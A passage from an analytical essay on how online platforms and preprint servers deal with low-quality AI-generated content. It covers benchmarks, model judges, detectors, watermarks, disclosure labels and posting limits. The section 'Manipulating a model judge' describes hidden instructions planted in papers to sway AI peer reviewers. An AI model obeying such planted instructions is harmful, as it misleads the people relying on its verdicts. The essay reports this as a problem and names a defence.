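One way to avoid the disagreement is to count specific patterns in the text. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each, and measured four patterns: exceeding the requested length, opening with the same five words every time, writing paragraphs of uniform length, and overusing stock constructions. Anyone can verify these counts, but the ranking of the models depended on how much weight each pattern got. None of 500 alternative weightings reproduced the full original order, though Mistral Large nearly always ranked worst, mainly because of its repeated openings.

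The researchers compared the ranking with votes from website visitors, who chose the sloppier of two texts. The votes showed no clear relationship with the counts, but there were too few votes to rule one out. The researchers also sent Pangram's detector 18 model-written texts, including some from both ends of the ranking. It labelled all of them 100% AI-generated, so its score could not be used to tell which were tedious.

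In the same study, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than the human writers did, and every model had a more varied vocabulary than those writers, contrary to two common beliefs about AI prose. A list of suspicious words can therefore go out of date quickly. Repeated openings may remain a useful sign for longer, but they can't be detected in a single post. A site could look for them across everything an account has published.

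*Science or Slop?* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs each AI-generated research paper with a human one on the same problem. A system scores both papers on six patterns of slop and is marked correct if it gives the human paper the lower score. This assumes that the human paper is always less sloppy. A system could do well by recognising AI writing and ignoring quality, and it would lose marks for correctly preferring a good AI paper to a bad human one. The benchmark does cover whole papers, including how the text fits the tables and code, and a lack of substance is harder to hide there than in a single paragraph.

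### Language models as judges

Because collecting thousands of labels is slow and expensive, a site can instead use a general-purpose language model to score each post or pick the better of two. Researchers call this using a model as a judge. The model needs no labelled examples, but its training gives it preferences, some of which benefit producers of slop.

The best-known bias in model judges is a preference for longer responses. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) cites research from 2024 that found this preference, but it seems largely to have disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in the responses' lengths and the verdict (below 0.011 for every model). They used one set of instructions and compared chatbot responses, so a judge of forum posts might still reward padding.

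Judges also favor formatted text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version more often than human readers did. The human comparison covered only 30 pairs, and the readers hardly agreed with each other, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even a small bias of this kind would be awkward for LinkedIn, where Roth complains of the "perfectly bulleted list".

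A preference for model-written text would do the most harm in classifiers that judge quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyses a study by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same thing. For products, all five models preferred GPT-4's description, choosing it between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

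Żatuchin found little sign that models recognise and favour their own prose. After allowing for how much the judges as a group favoured each model's writing, and how much each judge favoured AI text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, and the margin of error included zero. A preference that models share is worse for a site than a preference for their own text would be, because switching to another company's model wouldn't remove the bias, and a text that one judge chooses will probably be chosen by the others.

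These five models are old, and newer ones may be fairer. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for stories. Human readers rated the human and AI stories about equally on most qualities. The model judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave them all perfect marks for originality and some other qualities, although it was given no information about which stories were AI-written. A judge with this bias puts people who don't write like a model at a disadvantage, whereas a detector typically harms those who do.

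Testing a judge model before using it is difficult because simple measures can make it seem more reliable than it is. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict as human experts in 85% of comparisons, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes. A judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but it strongly favoured one of the two positions in which the texts appeared, choosing it about 69% of the time.

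The best judges did much better when the question had a right answer. On a set of problems that included mathematics and coding, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88, while the weakest judge scored 0.27. A site may therefore find a good model more useful for catching wrong answers than dull ones. That would suit a forum like Stack Overflow, whose voters tend to miss errors in confident prose.

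### Manipulating a model judge

When an AI model judges a text, the author can try to influence it by putting instructions in that text. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on the preprint server arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such papers. The instructions, often in white or microscopic type, asked for a favourable review.

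One defence was that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests, and a trap would work without a request for praise. The count of eighteen papers is probably too low, since an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

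*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that, in controlled studies, hidden instructions can change an AI reviewer's verdict, although some models resist them much better than others. A site can remove much of the danger by giving the model only the text a human reader would see.

Rewording is harder to guard against, because everyone sees the reworded text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another study, AI-generated papers with no real experiments received some favourable reviews. If a forum ranked posts with a similar AI judge, people would have more reason to polish their posts than to check their accuracy.

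### Rules against mass production

A site can restrict mass-produced content instead of judging each text. Google's spam policy on "scaled content abuse", introduced in March 2024, covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings and of little value to readers. It applies whether people, programs or both produced the pages. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against repetitious material "inauthentic content". Under this rule, channels that upload mass-produced or repetitive videos can't earn advertising money. Creators may use AI, and those who don't can still break the rule.

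It is easier to show that an account posts in bulk than to show that its posts are empty. A site can count the posts, measure the time between them and compare their wording, and two moderators who check the same numbers will agree. A rule against bulk posting also covers a good answer that somebody posts a thousand times. But it doesn't cover a person who publishes one empty AI essay a week, and on a site like LinkedIn, thousands of such people can fill a feed.

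There is little good evidence of how well these rules work. Google announced in April 2024 that its search results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content after that spring's changes. Google measured this by its own definition, as LinkedIn did for its 40% fall in views of slop. Google also changed its ranking systems at the same time, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the spam policy.

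Spotify said in July 2026 that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12 months, according to Rogelberg. The total gives a sense of the scale of such uploads, but it doesn't show what share of them Spotify caught or how many legitimate recordings it removed by mistake.

Mistakes are likely because useful pages can also be mass-produced. A transport company might publish an automatically generated page for each of its 10,000 bus stops, all nearly identical apart from the timetable but each useful to the people waiting at that stop. Google's policy would exempt these pages because the company isn't mainly trying to manipulate search rankings, but someone has to judge what the pages are for to apply that exemption.

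## Disclosure rules and labels

A site can tell readers that a model helped write a post instead of hiding the post, and let them decide whether to read on. An "AI label" can be a disclosure by the author, a detection label that the site adds after its software examines the post, or a mark that the AI tool embeds in its output. An embedded mark can be a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the content itself, or signed metadata, which is a record in a file that names the tool and shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

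Disclosures, detection labels and embedded marks describe a text's origin, not its quality. Disclosures depend on the author's honesty and detection labels on the detector's accuracy. An embedded mark is usually better evidence than either, but many tools don't add one, so a text without a mark may still be AI-generated.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

To watermark text, a company slightly changes how its model picks words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves before each choice, then makes green tokens a little more likely. Readers rarely notice, because several words would usually fit and the split changes at every step, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 will be green. If a watermarked model picks green 70% of the time,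 the same length of its text will have about 140, a total that fewer than one human text in ten million would reach by chance. Rewriting weakens the pattern because each token's colour depends on the token before it, so replacing one word disturbs two pairs of neighbouring tokens. If a paraphrase leaves a quarter of the pairs intact, the expected total falls to 110, which about one human text in eleven reaches.

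A watermark is harder to detect in a short post, even if nobody has rewritten the text. A 40-token comment from the same model would have about 28 green tokens, but 0.8% of human comments of that length would have at least that many. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

Signed metadata suits images and video better than forum posts, because pasting text into a post leaves the file's metadata behind. Even with images, the metadata can mislead. In May 2024 Meta began to apply a "Made with AI" label when it detected the industry's standard markers or when users disclosed AI use, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Several Photoshop tools triggered the label on pictures that were 99% untouched by AI, as PetaPixel reports in *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Readers took the label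 to mean that AI had made the picture, when the markers showed only that someone had used an AI tool. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover editing as well, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

The European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI both require AI services to put machine-readable markers in their output, according to Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. China was the only country they found whose national rules also require a label on any AI-generated content, including text, posted publicly online.

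### When honesty costs readers

Suppose an author drafts a post with a model. The post would normally get 1,000 readers, but a disclosure would put off 300 of them. If the site catches 5% of undisclosed AI posts and hides them from everyone, an author who doesn't disclose loses 50 readers on average. Disclosing loses six times as many.

Disclosure pays only when

chance of getting caught × readers lost if caught > readers lost by disclosing

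With 300 readers at stake, this gives the following break-even points:

| Penalty if caught | Readers lost | Disclosure pays if the site catches more than |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the post's readers | 500 | 60% |
| All of the post's readers | 1,000 | 30% |
| The readers of this post and the next two | 3,000 | 10% |
| The readers of this post and the next five | 6,000 | 5% |

If the penalty is 300 readers or fewer, disclosure never pays, however good the detector is.

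The 300 is invented, and the real number probably varies widely. Gao and colleagues note that studies of AI labels have found both gains and losses in engagement and trust. The loss can be large on discussion sites. One user of the EA Forum (2026), where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, wrote that they probably wouldn't read a post if a model had written half the words.

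A site with a weak detector can compensate with a heavier penalty, but that also punishes authors it flags by mistake. If the false positive rate is 1% and a flag reduces a post's readership by 6,000, authors who never use AI lose an average of 60 readers per post. The same inequality applies to them, so anyone who thinks their own chance of a false flag is above 5% would do better to falsely declare AI use. Detectors respond to style, so a few people may well face a risk that high.

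Most authors don't calculate like this, and many disclose because they think readers ought to know. A rule that relies on their conscience still puts them at a disadvantage to those who don't disclose.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum's moderators chose to make low-quality posts less visible, require authors to disclose AI writing at the top of the post, and let readers choose. They called this the "liberal" option. They rejected a ban, the "authoritarian" option, because some writers find models very helpful for getting ideas across and some readers don't mind the result. They also rejected relying on karma alone because they had seen many posts that looked good but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, and readers discover this only after spending time on them.

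The placement annoyed some readers. One argued that an essay's first line should draw people in or inform them, and suggested putting the notice after the introduction or at the end. A moderator replied that the notice was there so readers wouldn't get through half a post before learning that a model had written it. The first reader added that the warning box seemed to scare people into disclosing every use of AI, including copy-editing and feedback, which the policy didn't require.

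On 3 July 2026 the moderators dropped manual disclosure. They had seen people add needless notices when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. They had also seen low-effort AI posts whose authors opened by claiming to have substantially edited the text and to endorse it. Such a notice is worse than none because the author is using the disclosure to vouch for the post.

The forum now runs each new post through Pangram and gives it one of three labels, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or no label. The moderators chose broad bands so that they wouldn't have to rely on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label. Authors can see their label in advance by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. Those who disagree with it can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

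This removes most of the incentive problem. Two authors who post the same text get the same label, whether or not they are honest, and a false claim of heavy editing no longer helps. But authors can still gain by disguising the wording, and the draft preview lets them keep rewording an AI draft until the label disappears. The preview also lets people whose own style resembles AI writing sort out a mistaken label before anyone else sees it.

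The moderators say that Pangram was "remarkably accurate" when they used it privately to decide whether a post needed a disclosure. They give no figures, and they could hardly have noticed AI posts that both they and Pangram missed. The claim is plausible, because most forum posts are long, unaltered texts, and detectors did very well on such texts in independent tests.

Even when a post is labeled, the moderators' response depends on how the author used AI and how good the post is. They recommend some uses, such as correcting a non-native speaker's grammar or finding statistics that the author then checks. If an author has a model turn an outline into a post, publishes it unedited, and the result is bad, the moderators move it from the main listing to the author's personal blog. They use spam rules that predate the policy to ban people who feed popular posts to a model and publish its replies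 to build a reputation.

### LessWrong's marked blocks

LessWrong's initial policy, in 2025, let established users write with a model's help if they added significant value, met a high standard and vouched for everything in the result. They had to spend at least one minute per 50 words (20 minutes for a 1,000-word post), include only what they had verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers couldn't use AI text. Anyone else could put unedited model output in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, provided the post made sense without it.

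Only the author knows how many minutes they spent, so the moderators could enforce little except the clause about style. The moderators later wrote that this had made the rule a ban in practice, which they applied fairly consistently to new users and very inconsistently to established ones.

The 2026 rule, which LessWrong announced together with a new editor, replaces the standard based on effort with a definition of model output. Text counts as model output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a person wrote it and a model substantially edited it. Light editing by a model doesn't count. Code doesn't count either, and neither do facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help but put in their own words. Model output has to go in a marked block whose heading names the model, or in a collapsible section. Software screens the rest of the post and rejects it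 automatically if it scores above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold, and the screening now treats established users much like new ones.

Their main reason comes from an essay by another user, which argues that text from a language model is not testimony. Readers of a post want to know what its author thinks, and they may ask the author to defend a sentence. An author who didn't write the sentence may find on rereading that they aren't so confident in it. The moderators add that this is true whether or not models have minds, because the words still didn't come from the author. They are wary of heavy AI editing for the same reason, since a model often adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning without the author noticing.

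Several users objected that the definition covers too much. One established author dictates a full rough draft, gives a model the recording and samples of earlier writing, and edits the output. By this author's reading, the rule would have required marking several of their popular posts throughout, and they said they would have broken it or published elsewhere. In the terms of the payoff example, the mark would have harmed this author more than the risk of getting caught.

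The moderators answered that they hadn't been thinking of dictation, and that light editing of a transcript was fine. They also said that none of the posts in question looked like AI writing or would have triggered the software. This reassured the author but weakened the definition, because the rule now depended, at least in the hard cases, on how a post reads rather than how it was written. The announcement's only guidance on what counts as "substantially" edited is "We'll know it when we see it".

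The author who dictates suggested declaring instead that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator said this was roughly the right standard, but that authors can't be trusted to apply it to themselves and even users with high karma often get it wrong. Another writer gave the example of their own long series, which they dictated and had a model clean up. Two thirds of the way through, they saw nothing wrong with the results. They later decided that the drafts were useless to almost any reader and rewrote nearly every sentence, though they blamed the dictation more than the model.

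The moderators set blocks of model text apart mainly with a different typeface, because they wanted the marking to be unobtrusive so that nobody would feel punished for including such text. Some readers couldn't tell where a block ended, and one thought that only the paragraph containing the model's name was AI-generated. A more visible mark would help readers but also make authors more eager to avoid it.

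### Should a site judge only the content?

Critics on both forums ask why a site should care whether a person or a model chose the words. One EA Forum user pointed out that an author who restates a model's faulty research in their own words gets no label, while an author who checks every claim in an AI draft and reworks it many times gets one. A LessWrong user asked what purpose the policy served if moderators didn't trust authors, since they would still need some way to judge quality. Critics also expect scrupulous people to obey the rule and give up a useful tool while others ignore it.

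The moderators answer, correctly, that in practice readers can't judge content without first spending time on it. But a padded essay by a person wastes just as much time, so the argument supports labels for AI writing only as long as AI drafts are empty more often than human ones. Both teams of moderators say this is what they see in submissions.

Their other answer is that readers have reasons to care who wrote a text, whatever its quality. LessWrong posts often contain sentences such as "I was surprised by this result", and readers can't check these, just as voters couldn't check the invented life stories on r/changemyview. One of the forum's moderators cares more about the implicit promise that the person who posted a text found each statement in it worth saying. An EA Forum user wrote that karma can deal with bad research, but that readers can't tell from a text whose words they are,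 and people have a right to know whom they are talking to.

The critics have the better case for claims that a reader can check, because a wrong statistic is wrong no matter who wrote it, but the moderators are more persuasive about reports of experience and belief, where the author's identity is part of the content. A discussion forum has a lot of both, while a site that publishes repair instructions has mostly checkable claims.

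### Substack's scan button

Substack, which hosts newsletters, lets readers choose whether to check a post for AI text. They can select "scan for AI text" from a menu on any post published since the afternoon of 21 July 2026, and Pangram estimates the percentage of the post that is AI-generated, as McPhee reports in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (2026). Weinreich reports in *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community* (2026) that the scan works on posts of at least 100 words and has divided the site's users.

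Substack lets authors scan a post before they publish it and add a statement about how they wrote it. The company says it objects to AI text that passes for human writing, not to AI itself. It calls passing off AI text in this way "Claudefishing", after Anthropic's chatbot Claude and "catfishing", the use of a fake identity online. It is also considering settings that would let people choose how much AI content they see in replies and recommendations, according to *Substack导入AI检测工具Pangram* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company admits that detectors are imperfect (Begeek, *Substack veut démasquer les textes écrits par l'IA*, 2026).

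A button that readers have to press changes an author's incentives less than an automatic label does. If each of a newsletter's 1,000 readers has a 1 in 500 chance of scanning a given post, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. But on average only two will see the result, and the author will lose few readers unless those two tell the others. Paying subscribers may be more inclined to check, and angrier at what they find. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*, Spero, whose company supplies the scan, asks why he should read a newsletter that its author didn't bother to write. Readers who subscribe for one person's views may well agree, but those who want a digest of the week's court rulings may not care.

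### How much platforms label

Gao and colleagues audited the written rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They collected 2,518 webpages and kept the 361 that dealt with AI-generated content on the platforms. Just over two thirds of the platforms had explicit rules about such content. The most common rules were that it must follow the existing content rules and that users must disclose it. The other platforms relied on their general policies.

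A platform with a labeling rule may still label little of its AI-generated content. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, people saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Meta doesn't estimate how many AI-generated items went without a label, so these totals don't show what share it labeled. To find out, an auditor would have to post material known to be AI-generated and count the labels.

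The same figures suggest that few people who see a label look into it. Facebook recorded over 380 billion views of the label and over 26 million actions, such as a click to learn more, or roughly one action for every 15,000 views. Many people may have read the label's two words and needed no more information.

### Meta's rule of December 2026

Meta used to require labels on realistic AI video and audio but not on images, according to its help page. Many people ignored the requirement. On 2 December 2026, Meta extended it to realistic still images and introduced a penalty. If Meta detects unlabeled realistic AI content on Facebook or Instagram, it stops recommending the post, which may then reach only existing followers. Users can make the post eligible for recommendation again by disclosing that they used AI or by requesting a review and winning it, as Hutchinson reports in *Facebook expands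 AI disclosures* (2026). Accounts that repeatedly fail to label such posts face restrictions on the whole profile or page.

The rule exempts minimally edited images and obviously unreal content, such as cartoon dramas about fruit, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The exemption for minimal edits should prevent a repeat of the Photoshop labels. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026).

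Meta has also tried to reduce the drawbacks of disclosure. Adding the label doesn't itself reduce recommendations, and Meta will tell some creators before they post that its system has found signs of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The only remaining drawback for creators is losing viewers who scroll past when they see the label.

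The penalty for a first offence is also small, because it ends when the author discloses. Suppose again that the label puts off 300 people, and that a post loses another 200 while its reach is limited. Someone who gets caught and then discloses loses 500 viewers in total, so disclosing from the start loses fewer viewers on average only if Meta catches more than 60% of unlabelled posts. The restrictions on repeat offenders could make the rule work at lower detection rates, since an author whose whole profile loses recommendations may lose far more than one post's viewers.

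Instagram had made a similar change for accounts that feature an AI-generated person. When it introduced an "AI creator" label in May, it said the label wouldn't affect how widely it distributed their posts. It later told such accounts to add a new "AI-generated profile" label or lose recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

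Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the new rule well, because Meta has failed to remove so many realistic AI videos of abuse. The rule also doesn't cover text, so a Facebook page can publish a hundred AI-written articles a day with real photographs and not have to label any of them.

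## Limits on posting and on what spam can earn

Somebody can post a hundred AI-written articles a day because each one costs almost nothing and might earn something. Voters, flaggers and detectors must examine an article before acting on it. A site can also make posting more expensive, limit how much people post, or reduce what a post can earn, all without anyone reading the text.

### The effort test

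In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern proposed that on LessWrong and similar forums, writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. People read a comment assuming that its author tried to make it worth their time. Someone who skims a chatbot's answer and pastes it in gives readers nothing they couldn't have got by asking the chatbot themselves. The rule allows AI text if the author checks the references and improves the writing, and samples presented as AI output need no editing. Gwern regards other AI text as spam and recommends downvotes and bans.

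The test is for effort, which is useful mainly as evidence of what the author believes. Someone who worked on a post for an hour probably thinks it is worth reading, while someone who produced it in ten seconds may have no opinion. The test doesn't directly measure quality or whether a person or an AI wrote the post, so a person who spends a month on a hopeless theory of physics passes.

LessWrong used to ask authors to spend at least five times as long on a post as it takes to read, which is 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post read at 250 words a minute. But a site can't see how long an author spent. It can sometimes see that an author made no effort. 404 Media reports that arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review, bans authors for a year if their paper contains invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user. Authors can usually avoid this ban by reading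 their own paper once, so a site has to base its other limits on something it can measure.

### Charging for each post

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) suggested that a sender's computer should have to solve a moderately hard puzzle before sending each email. The puzzle would depend on the message and its recipient, so that nobody could reuse an old solution. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. If the puzzle takes ten seconds, one computer can send at most 8,640 emails a day, and a spammer who wants to send a million a day needs 116 computers. Someone who writes 20 emails a day would hardly notice the 200 seconds of computing.

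Puzzles also slow down honest senders. An old phone might need 100 seconds for a puzzle that a spammer's server solves in ten, and even at ten seconds per email, a charity with 50,000 subscribers would need almost six days to send one newsletter. Dwork and Naor proposed a secret shortcut for approved bulk mailings, but someone would have to approve them. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work*, calculated that a puzzle hard enough to make spam unprofitable would also stop many legitimate senders, partly because spammers can use other people's hijacked computers. Puzzles also add little to a spammer's expenses. Ten seconds of rented processor time costs around a hundredth of a cent, so a post that earns a tenth of a cent would still make a profit.

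*The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge a submission fee, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. Authors usually send a rejected paper to a lower-ranked journal, where new referees have to read it. A fee therefore reduces the total work for referees only if authors give up sooner, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. Similarly, a forum that charges for posts may just drive spammers to one that doesn't.

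A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee. Suppose a site takes a $5 deposit with each post and keeps it only if moderators reject the post. If they wrongly reject 5% of an honest author's posts and correctly reject 95% of a spammer's, the author loses 25 cents per post on average and the spammer loses $4.75. But moderators still have to read every post, and some people don't have $5 to spare or a bank card.

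### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv rations submissions instead of charging for them. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. In October, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

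A limit of two papers a month affects only people who would otherwise have submitted three or more. Suppose that in one month 30,000 people submit one paper each, 4,000 submit two and 500 submit four. The limit would remove at most 1,000 of those 40,000 papers, or 2.5%.

Real submissions seem to follow a similar pattern, at least in mathematics, where growth has been fastest. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used an AI agent for his analysis. He counted 3,945 mathematics papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later, excluding those also listed under computer science. About two thirds of the growth came from more distinct authors, and prolific authors weren't the main cause. He saw no fall in submissions during the first three weeks of the limit.

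The number of distinct authors in a month can rise without more newcomers if existing authors post more often. A mathematician who goes from posting one paper a year to one every three months will appear in four monthly counts a year instead of one, and will never come near the limit. Contaldi also found that the number of single-author mathematics papers rose by 70% within a year, which would fit people using AI for work they used to share with a colleague.

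The limit is also easy to get round because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors do the submitting. arXiv's FAQ tells co-authors to coordinate who submits, and Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill, a business that produces fake research for sale, can rotate submitters in the same way. Counting every author wouldn't necessarily help. *Position* (2026), which discusses similar limits at machine-learning conferences, suggests they mostly lead teams to drop minor contributors from the author list and submit the paper anyway.

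The October record doesn't prove that the limit failed, because submissions might have risen by more than 4.4% from September without it. In mathematics, year-on-year growth had reached 79% in August and 108% in September. Reducing the total also wasn't the only aim. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). The limit may be worth having even if it removes only 1,000 papers, as long as they are the ones that cause the most trouble. The number of support tickets and the length of the delays would measure its success better than the number of submissions.

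### Stricter quotas

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulates how two limits on submissions would affect peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The first is ICLR's own rule for new authors, which restricts submissions based on whether an author has had a paper accepted before. The second is a stricter, hypothetical limit that lets each lead author submit only the two papers they rate highest.

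| Rule | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Best 3% of papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | none blocked |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

The new-author rule saves very little work, and most of the papers it blocks come from beginners. The limit of two saves a quarter of the reviewing hours and affects beginners, who lead 29% of all papers, no more than others. Neither rule improves the quality of accepted papers. Papers from the worse half made up 10.4% of those accepted without a limit, 10.7% under the new-author rule and 11.1% under the limit of two.

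Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, is more optimistic, because a quota makes authors choose. Suppose that each author has M papers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit only K of them. If authors know which of their papers are best, the average value of those they submit is:

1 − (K + 1) ÷ [2(M + 1)]

Suppose each author writes ten papers, each equally likely to fall anywhere on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and may submit only two. If authors submit their best two, the average quality of submissions is 0.86, compared with 0.5 if they submitted everything. If AI lets each author write 20 papers of the same range of quality, the average rises to 0.93, and the referees have no more to read.

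If a fee deterred everyone equally, it would do slightly better than a quota that produced the same number of submissions. In the ten-paper example, the average value would be 0.90, because an author with four good papers could submit all four. But people differ in how much they mind paying. Suppose that everyone has eight papers and half of the authors mind the fee twice as much as the rest. To reduce submissions to an average of two per author, the fee has to be so high that those who mind it more submit nothing and the others submit four papers each. The average value would then be 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota.

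Lawford cites some evidence that authors can rank their own work. In a study of ICML, another machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are much worse at judging how good a paper is in absolute terms, but a quota only requires them to pick their best. The argument also assumes that they have good papers to choose from. If a paper mill produces 20 papers with no substance, the best two have none either, and the mill can get around a limit of two per person by finding ten people to submit them.

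### Gates for newcomers

Many forums hold a new member's first posts until a moderator approves them, and LessWrong also screens posts with software. First-post review works well against people who join only to leave an advertisement. It works less well against someone who gets approved with one decent AI-written post and then posts slop, unless the site can ban the account quickly and identity checks make it hard to open another.

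Sponsorship lets existing members decide who joins. Lobsters, a site for programmers, admits people only by invitation and publishes who invited whom, so a member who invites a spammer risks embarrassment. Sponsorship takes moderators little work and relies on what people know about each other from outside the site, which a chatbot can't easily fake.

arXiv used to let many newcomers in on the strength of an institutional email address. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that the surge in submissions came mainly from new submitters. He described watching his son ask a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes it had produced a complete paper without any real content, suggested arXiv and advised registering with an institutional email address. Such addresses were never good evidence of expertise, since alumni and hospital staff have them too. Since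 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs its editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Jones, 2026).

The rule didn't stop the growth either. Contaldi dates the sharp acceleration in mathematics submissions to March or April 2026, about two months after the rule took effect. People who had already posted in the same section didn't need an endorsement, and newcomers could co-author with someone who had one. The rule may still have kept out many bad papers by outsiders, but the submission counts can't show how many.

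arXiv's endorsement requirement probably also kept out some good submissions. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that the system puts people like them at a structural disadvantage. The researcher had told arXiv that they were disabled and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". An endorsement is evidence that somebody in the field knows the author, which is harder to get for a person working alone than for someone in a university department. Ginsparg would prefer endorsers to vouch for a paper's reasoning. That would be fairer, but endorsers would have to read each paper carefully, and those who receive many requests may refuse them all.

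### The curl bug bounty

A site can leave posting free and open to everyone but stop paying for it. The best-known example is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. From April 2019, its maintainers paid people who reported security flaws. They paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer.

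Chatbots let people enter this competition without knowing anything about security. A model can produce a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and the maintainers have to study the code to discover that. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% of all reports identified a real vulnerability. Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours per person.

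Even if only three people spend half an hour each on a report, it takes an hour and a half of the team's time. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports were real, so at the same rate each confirmed vulnerability would have taken less than ten hours.

Stenberg considered charging a fee that the project would refund for good reports. He thought it would probably slow people down, but it would be a hostile step for an open project, and somebody would have to handle the money. He also doubted that ending the rewards would stop the slop, because many of the people sending it believed they were helping. The situation hadn't improved by January 2026, and the project ended the bounty on the last day of that month. It also left HackerOne, the platform through which it received reports, but returned in March without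 the rewards.

A few months later, Stenberg said that the AI slop had stopped. The project was now receiving more reports than ever, most of them good and nearly all written with the help of AI. The maintainers had fewer invented flaws to disprove, but they were under even more pressure because they had to understand, fix and announce the real ones.

Ending the bounty may have reduced the slop, and the timing is consistent with this, but AI tools for finding flaws were also improving quickly. In the autumn of 2025, while the bounty was still running, one researcher sent curl a list of problems that AI tools had found, which led to about 50 fixes. The end of the rewards also can't explain why good reports increased. If the project had banned AI-written reports in 2025, it would have avoided the slop but missed most of the useful reports that followed.

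### Links and fraudulent streams

Spammers who post links want visitors or a better position in search results. In 2005 Google introduced "nofollow", a tag that sites can add to links in comments to stop them from improving the linked page's ranking. Comment spam continued, partly because people could still click the links and partly because a spammer using software has no reason to check which sites use the tag.

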